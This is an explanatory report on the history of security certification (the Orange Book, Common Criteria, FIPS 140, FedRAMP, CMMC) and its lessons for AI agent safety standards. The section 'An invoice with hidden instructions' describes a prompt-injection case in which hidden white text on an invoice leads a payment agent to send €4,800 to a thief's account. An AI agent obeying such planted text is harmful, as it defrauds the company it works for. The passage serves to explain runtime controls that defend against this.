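# What the history of security certification predicts for AI agent safety standards

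## Security certificates and controls on AI agents

A security standard is a published set of requirements that someone can check a product, system or organisation against. Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that the thing meets the standard. Governments have certified computer products since the 1980s, and insurers, the card-payment industry and internet engineers have written their own standards. In 2026 many of the same kinds of body are writing standards for AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through other software, with little or no step-by-step human direction.

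The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme on AI agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says that agents already work alone for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods. NIST worries that people will hold back from using agents if they have no reason to trust them.

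Certificates exist because buyers mostly cannot judge security for themselves. A bank can see what an encryption device costs and how fast it runs, but not whether it leaks keys. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a 2020 textbook chapter on security engineering, treats this as a market for lemons, in which bad products drive out good ones because customers cannot measure quality. Consumers are in the worst position, but according to the chapter, even the largest banks lack the staff to assess what they buy.

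### One certificate, from requirement to penalty

A company that wants to sell a cryptographic module to the US federal government needs a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for such modules. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that does the encrypting inside a larger product. Most of the requirements come from an international standard, and NIST has replaced some of that standard's annexes with its own. One requirement is that the module test its own integrity before it starts work.

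NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* sets out the following steps. The company designs the module, decides where its boundary lies, chooses an approved testing laboratory, and sends it the module and documentation. The laboratory is the assessor, which means it checks conformance. Under other standards, an auditor or a firm that scans networks may do this job. The laboratory's staff read the documents and source code, run the tests and write a report. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped to design or build, or in which it has a financial interest. If the module fails a requirement, the laboratory may work with the company to fix the problem before submitting anything, so the government might never receive a report of the failure.

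Assessors must also be checked through accreditation, which is official approval to carry out assessments. For FIPS 140-3, a separate national programme accredits the laboratories. Inspectors review the laboratory's management system and visit the site. Each tester must pass an exam of about a hundred questions and normally has to renew the qualification every four years.

The assessor then sends its report to the issuing body, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Officials review it and question the laboratory. If the answers satisfy them, they issue a numbered certificate and add the module to a public list. NIST calls this "validation", but it is certification in the sense above.

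The buyer comes last in the chain. A federal agency has little choice but to buy a validated module, because NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated one as unprotected plaintext. The agency looks up the certificate number and checks that the version on offer is the one the laboratory tested. A rival vendor may advertise its product as "FIPS 140-3 compliant" rather than validated, which means only that the vendor believes the product meets the requirements. Such a statement by the maker or operator itself is called self-attestation.

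ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, draws the same line. It reserves "certification" for statements by a party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. It has no term for a statement by a buyer who has checked the product, although some of the best-known government schemes worked that way and are commonly called certification too.

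Anyone, including a competitor or an academic, can challenge a certificate by sending the issuing body specific technical evidence that it is wrong. The body sends the evidence to the laboratory that did the original testing for its opinion, then makes its own decision. It can remove the module from the active list and investigate the laboratory's methods.

The US government can also use the False Claims Act to recover losses from contractors that bill it on false pretences. In September 2023 a Verizon subsidiary agreed to pay $4,091,317 over a service that connected federal agencies to the internet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cooperating Federal Contractor Resolves Liability for Alleged False Claims*, the service did not fully satisfy three required security controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Civil Cyber-Fraud Settlement Highlights Potential for Cooperation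 Credit* (2023) that one of these controls required cryptography validated under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The settlement was one and a half times the government's stated loss. Settlements are usually twice the loss, and the firm attributes the lower multiple to Verizon's self-reporting and cooperation. The settlement resolved only allegations, without a finding of liability, and the government did not accuse anyone of holding a false certificate.

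The same law can apply to a false self-attestation. The National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) describes an Alabama defence contractor that gave its own cybersecurity the maximum score of 110. Government auditors checked in 2024 and, by the government's account, scored it below zero. In both cases, the supplier paid because of its obligations or statements to its customer. A certificate carries no such penalty unless a contract or statute adds one. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not, of itself, provide any legal guarantee.

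### Who writes standards, and what gives them force

The force of a standard is how much someone loses by ignoring it, whether through lost sales, fines, blocked access to a network, lost insurance or liability in court. A company that sells encryption to federal agencies would lose all of that business if it ignored FIPS 140-3, while one that sells only to households may lose almost nothing.

Governments, industries and open communities all write these standards. Governments wrote FIPS 140 and, before it, the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computer systems. Industries write standards where they bear the losses or want a common way of doing things. American insurers, alarmed by fires from electric lightbulbs, set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894, and by 1913 it was also approving security products. The card-payment industry has its own rules for firms that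 handle card data. The best-known open community is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most of the internet's basic protocols. Governments have no formal role in it, and its engineers expect a proposal to come with a working implementation.

The history of networking suggests that government standards won't necessarily have the most force. In the 1980s the international standards bodies drew up a complete set of rules for connecting computers, called Open Systems Interconnection. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that the European Community, IBM and other large vendors endorsed it, and that both American and European authorities mandated its use. The competing protocols, TCP/IP, already had a working network and a fast-growing number of users. By the early 1990s many of the committees working on the official rules were coordinating by email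 over TCP/IP, and the mandates faded. Ignoring TCP/IP meant losing contact with everyone who used it, which turned out to be worse than ignoring a government's preference.

Most regimes also have more than one kind of sponsor. FIPS 140-3 takes most of its text from an international standard, relies on independent laboratories for testing, and gets its force from a rule about what federal agencies may use. This mix is partly deliberate, as the White House budget office, OMB, has a standing policy that agencies should rely as little as possible on standards unique to government. The NIST programme on agents follows the same pattern, supporting industry-led standards and protocols that open-source communities maintain. An assessment of a standard should therefore identify both who wrote it and who can impose consequences for ignoring it, since these are often different parties.

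### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its accounts mailbox and payment system so that the agent can read and pay invoices. Each request the agent makes to act through other software, such as to open a message or send money, is a tool call. Many agents now make these calls in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Bucknall and colleagues put the number of tools that support it at more than 170,000.

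A company's AI agent receives an invoice for €4,800 that appears to come from a longtime supplier. A line at the bottom, in white text on a white background, says that the supplier has changed banks and that the money should go to a new account today. A clerk would not see this line, but the agent reads all the text, and its model cannot reliably distinguish its employer's instructions from those a stranger has typed into a document. Placing text in what an agent reads so that it follows an outsider's instructions is called prompt injection. If the attack works, the agent asks the payment system to send the €4,800 to a thief. The agent's credentials are genuine, so there is no obvious reason for the payment system to reject the request.

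An agent's request to make a payment can still be checked before the payment is made. A runtime control is a check that operates while the agent is running and can allow, block, alter or log an action, or refer it to a human. A hook is a fixed point in the agent's operation at which the surrounding software calls such a control. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) would usually put the hook where tool calls leave the agent, because an action can still be inspected there before it has any effect outside the agent. Competing specifications for such hooks and controls already exist.

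Koch describes a purchasing agent with two rules that fit this case: only approved vendors may receive orders, and a human must approve anything above €5,000. The spending limit would not stop the €4,800 invoice, and a thief who knew of the limit would pick a sum just below it. Whether the vendor list helps depends on what the control checks. If it compares the supplier's name with the list, the payment goes through, because the name is real. If it compares the account number, it finds no match and can block the payment or hold it for human review. The reviewer still needs to see that the account has changed, or they may well approve a bill from a familiar firm.

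The account check doesn't need to detect the hidden text, so it would also stop the payment if the model had misread a digit. This is much of the appeal of runtime controls, but they don't suit every rule. Koch considers a rule suitable when the software has the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is clear-cut, and a later review would come too late. A rule limiting payments to listed accounts meets all three conditions. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not, because someone has to judge what is fair.

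### What to ask of a certification regime

A firm buying this agent is in much the same position as the bank with its encryption device. It cannot easily tell whether the account check works or whether the agent can get around it. How much a certificate would help depends on five questions: what makes the standard binding, who assesses the product, what the certificate covers, how it keeps up with change, and what happens to security. The same questions apply to a government computer of the 1980s and an agent in 2026.

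Enforcement comes first, because companies may never seek assessment against a standard they can ignore without penalty. The next consideration is who loses money if the assessor does a poor job. *Assurance and Sustainability* distinguishes evaluations by the party that will rely on the result from evaluations by a third party. An insurer that tests locks has a-financial reason to test them well, because it pays for some of the burglaries. A laboratory hired by a vendor could lose its accreditation for poor work, but it also has an incentive to keep the vendor as a customer.

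A certificate's scope is the parts, configuration and assumed surroundings it covers, and it is often narrower than a buyer would guess. A vendor may build a certified cryptographic module into a larger product and advertise the certification, but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. Koch points out that a company can satisfy an organisational standard for managing AI while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls. In the invoice case, a certificate might cover the code that compares account numbers but not the list of accounts or whether every payment passes through the hook.

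Products and attacks both change after a product is certified. Some bank vaults are certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a modern angle grinder gets through them in much less. Repairing software also changes the product that the assessor tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) states that the original version of a module keeps its certificate and the patched version does not have one, yet NIST strongly recommends patching. A buyer may therefore have to choose between a certified module with a known vulnerability and a repaired one without a certificate. Recertification addresses this by repeating the assessment after time has passed or the product has changed, and NIST has a faster procedure for security fixes. NIST also moves a certificate to a "historical" list once the documents behind it are more than five years old, and agencies should not put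 that module into new systems.

Whether certification improves security is the hardest question to answer. A certificate is evidence that a product met certain requirements when it was tested. Finding out whether its owners then suffered fewer break-ins requires breach reports, vulnerability counts or insurance claims. *Assurance and Sustainability* argues that third-party evaluation, which was supposed to make risks more transparent, became a liability shield, above all in the public sector and in regulated industries such as banking. This claim rests on an experienced engineer's judgement rather than on measurement. Testing it would require comparing certified products or firms with similar uncertified ones, and allowing for the possibility that more careful firms were the ones that applied.

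## Government evaluation of products, from the Orange Book to Common Criteria

In the 1980s the US government ran the first large programme to certify the security of computer products. It examined commercial operating systems itself, without an independent third party, and expected its own defence and intelligence agencies to buy the ones that passed. This avoided the conflict of interest that arises when a vendor hires the laboratory that examines its product, but the programme had other problems.

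### The malicious user

In the 1960s the armed forces protected classified data by locking the computer in a vault and admitting only people with the right clearance. This stopped working when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, from terminals elsewhere. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified missions but occasionally a secret one. By 1970 the command wanted to handle both on the same mainframe, with some users who had no clearance. A Defense Department task force had just concluded that nobody could build such a system securely with existing technology.

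The Air Force convened a panel of experts to work out what computer security would require. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), said that the designers of existing systems had planned for accidents but never for a malicious user, someone with a genuine account who writes a program to seize control of the machine. Every known test team that had tried to break into such systems had succeeded. Anderson doubted that fixing the holes they found would help much, because nobody could know whether others remained. Even if a team found none, the system's security would still be unknown.

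The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what the first program's user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell operating system called GCOS III failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system handled programs' input and output, such as reading a file, and most of it ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse, and testers had broken into it several times, so it was not tamper-proof.

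Anderson assumed that the government would pay for the research, write a specification and invite bids. Lipner, who sat on Anderson's panel, is now surprised that its report did not discuss a commercial industry in which the government was one customer among many. The Air Force's main attempt to build a system of this kind ended in 1976 when the funding collapsed. Some senior Air Force executives had always believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving.

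In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Defense Department official, shifted the government toward publishing criteria and evaluating vendors' commercial products against them, in the hope that vendors would build better ones. Vendors disliked this less than the prospect of building to a government design. The department set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and published the criteria in August 1983, in an orange cover.

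### Seven classes, from D to A1

The Department of Defense (1985) sorted systems into seven classes, with the main division between the C classes and the B classes. In C systems the controls are discretionary, meaning the owner of a file decides who else may read it. Systems rated B1 or higher also have mandatory controls. They label each file with its classification and enforce the rules regardless of the owner's wishes, so a user with a Secret clearance cannot open a Top Secret file. A program that is reading Top Secret data also cannot write to a file that Secret users can read, because a malicious program could otherwise copy Top Secret data into it.

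The last column of the table adds up Lipner's yearly counts of completed evaluations, which include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class | not counted |
| C1 | Separation of users, who can protect their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability through logins and an audit record; finer access control | 32 |
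| B1 | Labels on data and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy; mandatory controls over everything in the system; a search for covert channels, the indirect routes by which data can leak | 6 |
| B3 | A full reference monitor, with all code not needed for security stripped out of it | 5 |
| A1 | No new functions; formal verification of the design | 4 |

Anderson's three requirements applied in full only from B3 upwards. Of the 76 evaluations over fifteen years, nine were at those classes.

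Each Orange Book class bundled a set of features with a degree of assurance, meaning the grounds for believing that the features work. No class suited a buyer who wanted strong evidence about a simple product without security labels. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post written for the thirtieth anniversary of the criteria, treats these bundles as both a strength and a problem.

A vendor could consult the evaluators while designing a product. For the formal evaluation, the vendor handed over source code, design documents and a working system, and a government team tested the product against each requirement. At class A1, the team also had to devise at least 25 attacks of its own and spend three to six months on testing. The team told the vendor about vulnerabilities as it found them, so the vendor could fix them before the evaluation ended. The centre then published a report and added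 the product and its class to a public list.

The class applied only to the product. Before an agency could use the product for classified work, an official still had to approve the whole installation, including its users, premises and procedures.

### Few buyers above C2

The centre's staff expected vendors to start at C2 and move up. They called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory controls and thought the interesting evaluations would come at B2 and above. By 1990, according to Lipner, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at B2 or higher. Three products had passed at B1, and vendors had completed twelve evaluations at C2.

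Products in the higher classes had hardly any customers. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for PCs, and then gave it to a security consultancy that Walker had founded. Another system, LOCK, aimed to exceed even A1. Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, an account from inside the project, reports that a couple of dozen systems were deployed in military command centres.

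Certified products also arrived late. Ross Anderson (not the James Anderson of the 1972 report) and Fuloria describe in *Certification and Evaluation* how a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process and then often spent two or three years in it. By the time a product was certified, the rest of the market had moved on.

Anderson and Fuloria add that a computer holding data at more than one level of classification eventually needed an Orange Book certificate. Agencies could avoid this requirement by continuing to run separate computers for separate levels, or by clearing every user to the highest level. The 1972 panel had listed both practices among the costs of doing without secure systems. The low sales suggest that many agencies continued these practices.

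People who did use mandatory controls often found them maddening. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* a Pentagon system of the late 1960s called ADEPT-50, which worked on a related principle. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and restricted it to people with permission to see all of those files. Users would save and close a file, then find they could no longer access it.

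Lipner reports that Navy researchers later tried mandatory controls in a military email system and found the system almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs from the controls, but every exemption weakened the mathematical case that the system was secure. The planners had also counted on commercial customers, but by 1990 it was clear that those customers didn't need mandatory controls and wouldn't use them.

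### Arguments over what the criteria meant

Even vendors that aimed for a low class could be surprised by their rating. A May 1982 draft of the criteria gave examples for each class and named RACF, an IBM add-on that controlled access to mainframe data, as a candidate for C2. The final text omitted the examples. When the centre announced its first results in 1984, RACF received the lower rating of C1.

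The surviving documents do not explain why. Discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought such a control would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, had the control and received C2. Lipner concedes that IBM should have anticipated this from the text, so the RACF case is better evidence that a vendor relied on an early draft than that evaluators invented requirements.

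Other disputes were harder to foresee. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files, and one dispute was over whether these included the channels through which two running programs exchange messages. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but other people did the evaluating. One vendor had a computer that was used only for administration and that no untrusted user or program could reach. The evaluators still required it to have an isolated security core.

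Vendors and evaluators argued about such points in an online forum, which received more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Vendors also complained about paperwork. The C2 requirements call for little design documentation, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on much more, and vendors hired people to write documents that were of no use to their own developers. Lipner says the evaluators added this demand, but the 1985 edition of the Orange Book may already have required it. Its appendix on procedure lists "complete design documentation" among the things a vendor must supply, so a vendor that read only the requirements for its class would have underestimated the work.

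Lipner was at Digital Equipment when the criteria came out, so this is partly a vendor's view. Lipner also records the evaluators' fair answer that they could not judge a system they did not understand. But although the evaluators worked for the same government as the buyer, they did not share the buyer's need to have a product soon. Asking for one more document took them little effort, while the delay could lose a vendor a year's sales.

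### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a federal committee issued a policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", requiring agencies that handled national-security information to use C2 systems. Lipner thinks the policy worked. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, and a government customer would then have had trouble finding a commercial system that hadn't been through one.

The counts are broadly consistent with this. Vendors completed 20 evaluations across all classes in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Evaluations often took two or three years, so a peak shortly after the deadline is about what one would expect. The increase is less impressive than it looks, because many of the later evaluations were repeats for new versions of products. It also extended beyond C2. After 1990, vendors completed 20 evaluations at C2 and 24 at B1,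 where they had previously completed four. A B1 product had every feature that C2 required, so the policy may have encouraged B1 evaluations too.

The policy succeeded because it required something close to what vendors already sold. A mainframe product with passwords and file permissions needed moderate work to reach C2, and the vendor could sell the result to banks as well as to the Pentagon. A B2 system needed a different design and had almost no civilian buyers. Federal purchasing could get vendors to finish and document a set of features, but not to rebuild an operating system.

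The government got its certified products partly by lowering its aims. A C2 system has no mandatory controls, so it could not have solved the Military Airlift Command's 1970 problem. Some ratings were also very narrow. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) points out that Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection or removable media.

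### Rival schemes and a common catalogue

The American centre accepted products only from American vendors, so other governments started schemes of their own. By 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had harmonised theirs as the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC, which the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) compares with the Orange Book. A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic now had to go through two evaluations. Unlike the Americans, the Europeans used government laboratories only for the highest levels of evaluation. Commercial laboratories did the rest, under government supervision and at the vendor's expense.

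Talks about a single scheme began in the early 1990s. Late in the decade the major governments agreed to recognise each other's evaluations under a new standard, the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. Commercial laboratories carried out the evaluations, as they had in Europe.

The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book's fixed classes with a catalogue of security requirements. A government or an industry group selects from it to write a protection profile, which states what threats to assume for one type of product and what protection the product must provide. In Schneier's example, a profile for smart cards might require resistance to cloning and physical reverse engineering, while one for firewalls would look quite different. The vendor then writes a security target for its own product, stating its security functions, the assumptions behind them, and which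 profile it meets, if any. The laboratory checks the product against the security target, so a carelessly chosen target can make a certificate nearly worthless.

A separate scale of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The Orange Book had combined this measure with the product's security features in a single rating. A simple device can now have a very thorough evaluation, and a buyer can't tell from the level alone what the device protects against.

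Mutual recognition was the main attraction for vendors, because the expense of an evaluation is easier to justify when it opens many markets instead of one. By about 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. The number of evaluations rose steeply under the new standard, according to Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, which is based on every report since 1984 that the security writer Rick Smith could find.

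However, the international agreements recognized ratings only up to a certain level. BAE Systems (2012) announced that STOP OS, a descendant of SCOMP, had reached EAL4+, the highest rating then covered. The "plus" stands for some requirements beyond the standard level-4 package. The Orange Book's planners had wanted vendors to keep seeking higher ratings, but a vendor that paid for a deeper examination could not rely on other countries to accept it, which weakened the incentive to attempt one.

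### Narrower tests after 2014

For some years Common Criteria evaluations resembled the old ones, with thick design documents and frequent rulings on how to interpret the criteria. Outside researchers had begun to publish flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better than the rest. As early as 2005 some national schemes were questioning the process. The members eventually decided that their detailed study of design documents had brought no benefit, and they turned to profiles that name specific features and the tests for each.

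Broad evaluation of operating systems had been central to the Orange Book. In early 2014, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, stated that such evaluation did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

NIAP continued to certify operating systems. Its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) was a heavily revised set of requirements, divided into areas such as cryptography and the protection of user data. Testing against such requirements costs less, and different laboratories should get the same result. The 1972 panel's objection that testing alone cannot show a system to be secure still applies. In effect, certification under the scheme is no longer an attempt to show this, and a certificate means only that particular functions passed particular tests.

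Recent American rules are meant to keep those tests meaningful. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the commercial testing firm atsec, explains that since February 2025 a protection profile has had to cover the main purpose for which a product is marketed. A firewall vendor, for instance, should not be able to earn a listing for its login screen alone. Under rules NIAP revised in May 2025, known vulnerabilities that it considers "crucial" keep a product off its list. atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* raises the question of what counts as crucial, much as vendors once asked about named objects. atsec also reports that compliance with the NSA's approved suite of cryptographic algorithms becomes mandatory in the scheme from 2027.

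The European Union has moved its members' separate schemes into a single one, EUCC, which still uses the Common Criteria for evaluations. The European Commission adopted the rules in January 2024, and they have applied since February 2025. EUCC certificates come at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. Vendors can choose whether to take part unless another law requires it.

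### Judging the results

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives appear to outweigh its positives. It failed to create a rich supply of high-assurance systems, and in 2014 only SCOMP's descendant was still on sale. The programme also drew researchers, and to some extent vendors, into years of work on mandatory controls, formal models and documents that customers did not value.

On the other hand, the features that C2 required, such as access permissions on files, are common in operating systems today. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Some evidence suggests they would have added at least a few. RACF, ACF2 and a third add-on for IBM mainframes were on sale in 1982, before the government published its criteria, so some customers were already paying for access control. The purchasing policy may have mattered more for vendors whose customers were not asking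 for such features.

Baker considers a longer history in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* and is slightly more positive than Lipner. Baker thinks that setting security standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found in sixty years, but calls it "at best a partial success". The two judgements are compatible, because Lipner is weighing one programme against its cost. Even he allowed that the international cooperation on evaluation that grew out of the programme might eventually make its benefits outweigh that cost.

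Smart cards are the usual example of high-assurance evaluation that worked. They suit the method because a card performs a few fixed tasks and its attackers' aims are easy to state. Anderson and Fuloria describe profiles that concentrate on making a card hard to tamper with or copy, which covers a large part of what an issuer cares about. Card makers also had a powerful customer, unlike the makers of B2 operating systems. By 2001 Visa was using the Common Criteria to specify security levels for hardware and software.

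Schneier expected the standard to succeed only in a few isolated areas, and he regarded Visa's use as a special case that nobody else could copy. Neither Schneier nor Anderson and Fuloria measured whether evaluated cards were harder to attack, so the case for the standard here rests on its adoption and on how well the method suits the product. A secure card can also be part of a system that is easy to attack. Europe's profiles for electronic signature devices favoured smart cards, which have no trustworthy screen or keypad of their own. Anderson and Fuloria note that an attacker who infects the attached PC can make the card sign a transaction that its owner never saw.

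## Security rules in government contracts and product law

The Orange Book's purchasing policy led vendors to certify ordinary products, but not to build much more secure ones. Later US rules also relied on the government's power as a customer. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, puts federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year, and suppliers have to accept the government's conditions to win them. Many then use the same practices in their commercial work. The European Union has gone further by making security requirements a condition of selling a product.

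| Regime | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Who assesses | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | Vendors of encryption to federal agencies | An agency needs to encrypt sensitive data | Accredited laboratories, then a US–Canadian government office | In force; the timetable closed new systems to version 140-2 in September 2026 |
| FedRAMP | Cloud providers that serve federal agencies | An agency puts its data in the service | Accredited assessors, then government officials | In force; an older and a newer route coexist |
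| CMMC | Defence suppliers and their subcontractors | A contract involves non-public government information | Mostly the supplier itself | Third-party stage suspended in July 2026 |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Federal agencies | A 2017 executive order | No outside assessor | Voluntary for companies |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Nobody | The maker applies for the label | Accredited laboratories and label administrators | Lead administrator withdrew in December 2025 |
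| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products | Sale in the EU | Mostly the maker | Reporting duties start in September 2026, the rest in December 2027 |

### FIPS 140 and the queue for certificates

In 1965 Congress gave NIST the job of writing standards for federal computing, and most of them had little influence. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) counts 27 standards in the first decade, many of them on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for counties. NIST issued another 97 in the second decade, but it has since withdrawn nearly all the standards from both decades. The encryption standard is one of the few that still matter.

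Certification of encryption products has lasted partly because agencies cannot opt out. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 ended the power of agency heads to waive mandatory federal standards. In the Orange Book years, agencies could use separate computers to get around the requirements, but an agency that has to encrypt sensitive data has no similar way around this rule. Other rules also depend on the certificate. Security requirements for defence suppliers include using validated cryptography, so a company that makes aircraft parts may need a certified encryption product.

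The vendor pays for the testing but can spread the cost over every copy it sells. Delay is harder to deal with. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that after a laboratory submits its report and pays a fee, NIST assigns the report to a reviewer "as resources become available". New laboratories can open to meet demand, but every report still goes through the same government office. By 2024, waits of more than a year were common. NIST began issuing some interim certificates, which follow a lighter review and last two years instead of five. Not all of the delay is NIST's fault, since a review can also stall while the laboratory or vendor answers questions.

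The change from version 140-2 to 140-3 made the queue worse because vendors had to replace certificates for products they were already selling. Laboratories could submit modules under the new version from September 2020. From April 2022, according to NIST's timetable, the office accepted a 140-2 report only if it left the expiry date of an existing certificate unchanged. All remaining 140-2 certificates were to move to the historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies could decide whether to accept the risk of keeping a module on that list if they already ran it, but a vendor needed a 140-3 certificate by that day to support new federal sales, as Gervis warned in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (2025).

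Many vendors started late or were held up in testing. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs, a project that collects certification records, lists 231 modules that were still with laboratories on 1 May, less than five months before the deadline. These modules had not yet joined the government's queue. One of them, a storage adapter made by Microchip, had been on the list since August 2024. NIST's *IUT List* shows that a module for a cockpit voice and flight data recorder entered testing in August 2026 and was still being tested in late November.

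### FedRAMP and automated evidence

When federal agencies began moving their data to commercial cloud services, each had to review the security of the same few providers. The White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, in 2011 so that one agency could reuse another's review. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022.

Under FedRAMP's original procedure, a provider finds an agency willing to sponsor it. The provider writes a security plan explaining how it meets each of several hundred requirements, and hires an accredited assessor to test them. An official at the sponsoring agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the FedRAMP office reviews the file so that other agencies can rely on it. After that, the provider sends monthly vulnerability reports and has an assessor return every year.

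FedRAMP took about six years to authorise its first hundred services and had passed 300 by 2023, a small number next to the thousands of cloud products that businesses can buy. Providers told federal auditors in a review published in 2024 that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million, and the work often took a year or more. Small companies also had trouble finding a sponsor, because an agency had little reason to sponsor a product it had never used and could not use the product until someone had sponsored it.

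In March 2025 the programme announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x. It drops most of the written explanation and requires providers to demonstrate a shorter list of "key security indicators", as far as possible with automated checks. One indicator requires everyone who logs in to use a second factor that is hard to intercept. Under the old procedure, the provider described its login policy in the security plan, and the assessor checked a sample of accounts. Under 20x, the provider can run a program that queries its login system at regular intervals and publishes the result in a form an agency's computers can read. The assessor mainly checks whether the program measures what the provider says it does. In the first pilot, which covered low-risk services, providers did not need a sponsor.

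Automation reduces the work of writing documents and helps keep them current. It works best for facts that a computer can look up, such as whether a disk is encrypted, but it is harder to check automatically whether staff would respond well to a break-in. A faulty check could also keep reporting success every day and look more authoritative than an old document.

FedRAMP authorised more than a hundred services in the 2025 fiscal year, over twice as many as in the year before, even though the new route had not fully opened. Most of these came through the older procedure, which suggests that slow government review, and not only the documents, had caused a large part of the delay. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits assessors for the Defense Department's supplier programme, complains that contractors struggle to tell whether a cloud provider's FedRAMP status is valid now that two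 older versions and 20x are all in use. Contractors need to know because defence rules restrict which cloud services they may use for sensitive information.

### CMMC and the return to self-attestation

Defence suppliers hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Since 2016 the federal government has required companies that hold non-public information about its contracts to meet 15 basic security requirements. The Defense Department has required companies that hold a more sensitive category, controlled unclassified information, to meet 110 requirements. For several years, suppliers only had to state that they complied.

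In 2019, at the Secretary of Defense's request, the department's inspector general audited whether contractors had adequate protection against internal and external threats (*Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*, 2019). They routinely did not, according to FCW's *Defense contractors aren't securing sensitive information, watchdog finds* (2019). Schoemaker adds that the auditors examined nine contractors and found that they had neglected even some of the most basic controls. Nine companies are too few to give a failure rate for the whole industry, but all nine had a contractual duty to comply, so the audit was good evidence that the department could not rely on contractors' promises alone.

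The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same 110 requirements, admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the government inspection that followed. It explains that technical staff were reporting on their own work to their managers, who could read every gap as a failure. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but the same awkwardness would arise in most companies.

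The department responded by establishing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, in 2020. Most of the requirements already existed, and CMMC added checks that suppliers met them. The original plan would have sent assessors to most suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers and government agencies protested, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler version. By Schoemaker's figures, the revision cut the number of suppliers that needed an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

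The revised programme has three levels. At level 1, a supplier assesses itself every year against the 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and most suppliers with defence-related information were to hire an accredited assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government inspectors do the assessment. Suppliers at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

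*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the department's cost estimates for a single assessment, which range from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type. Schoemaker uses annual averages from a draft of the rule, about $14,300 for self-assessment and about $37,000 for outside certification. Neither set of estimates includes the cost of meeting the requirements. To meet them, the Cyber AB used an outside security firm and a special, very expensive version of Microsoft's cloud.

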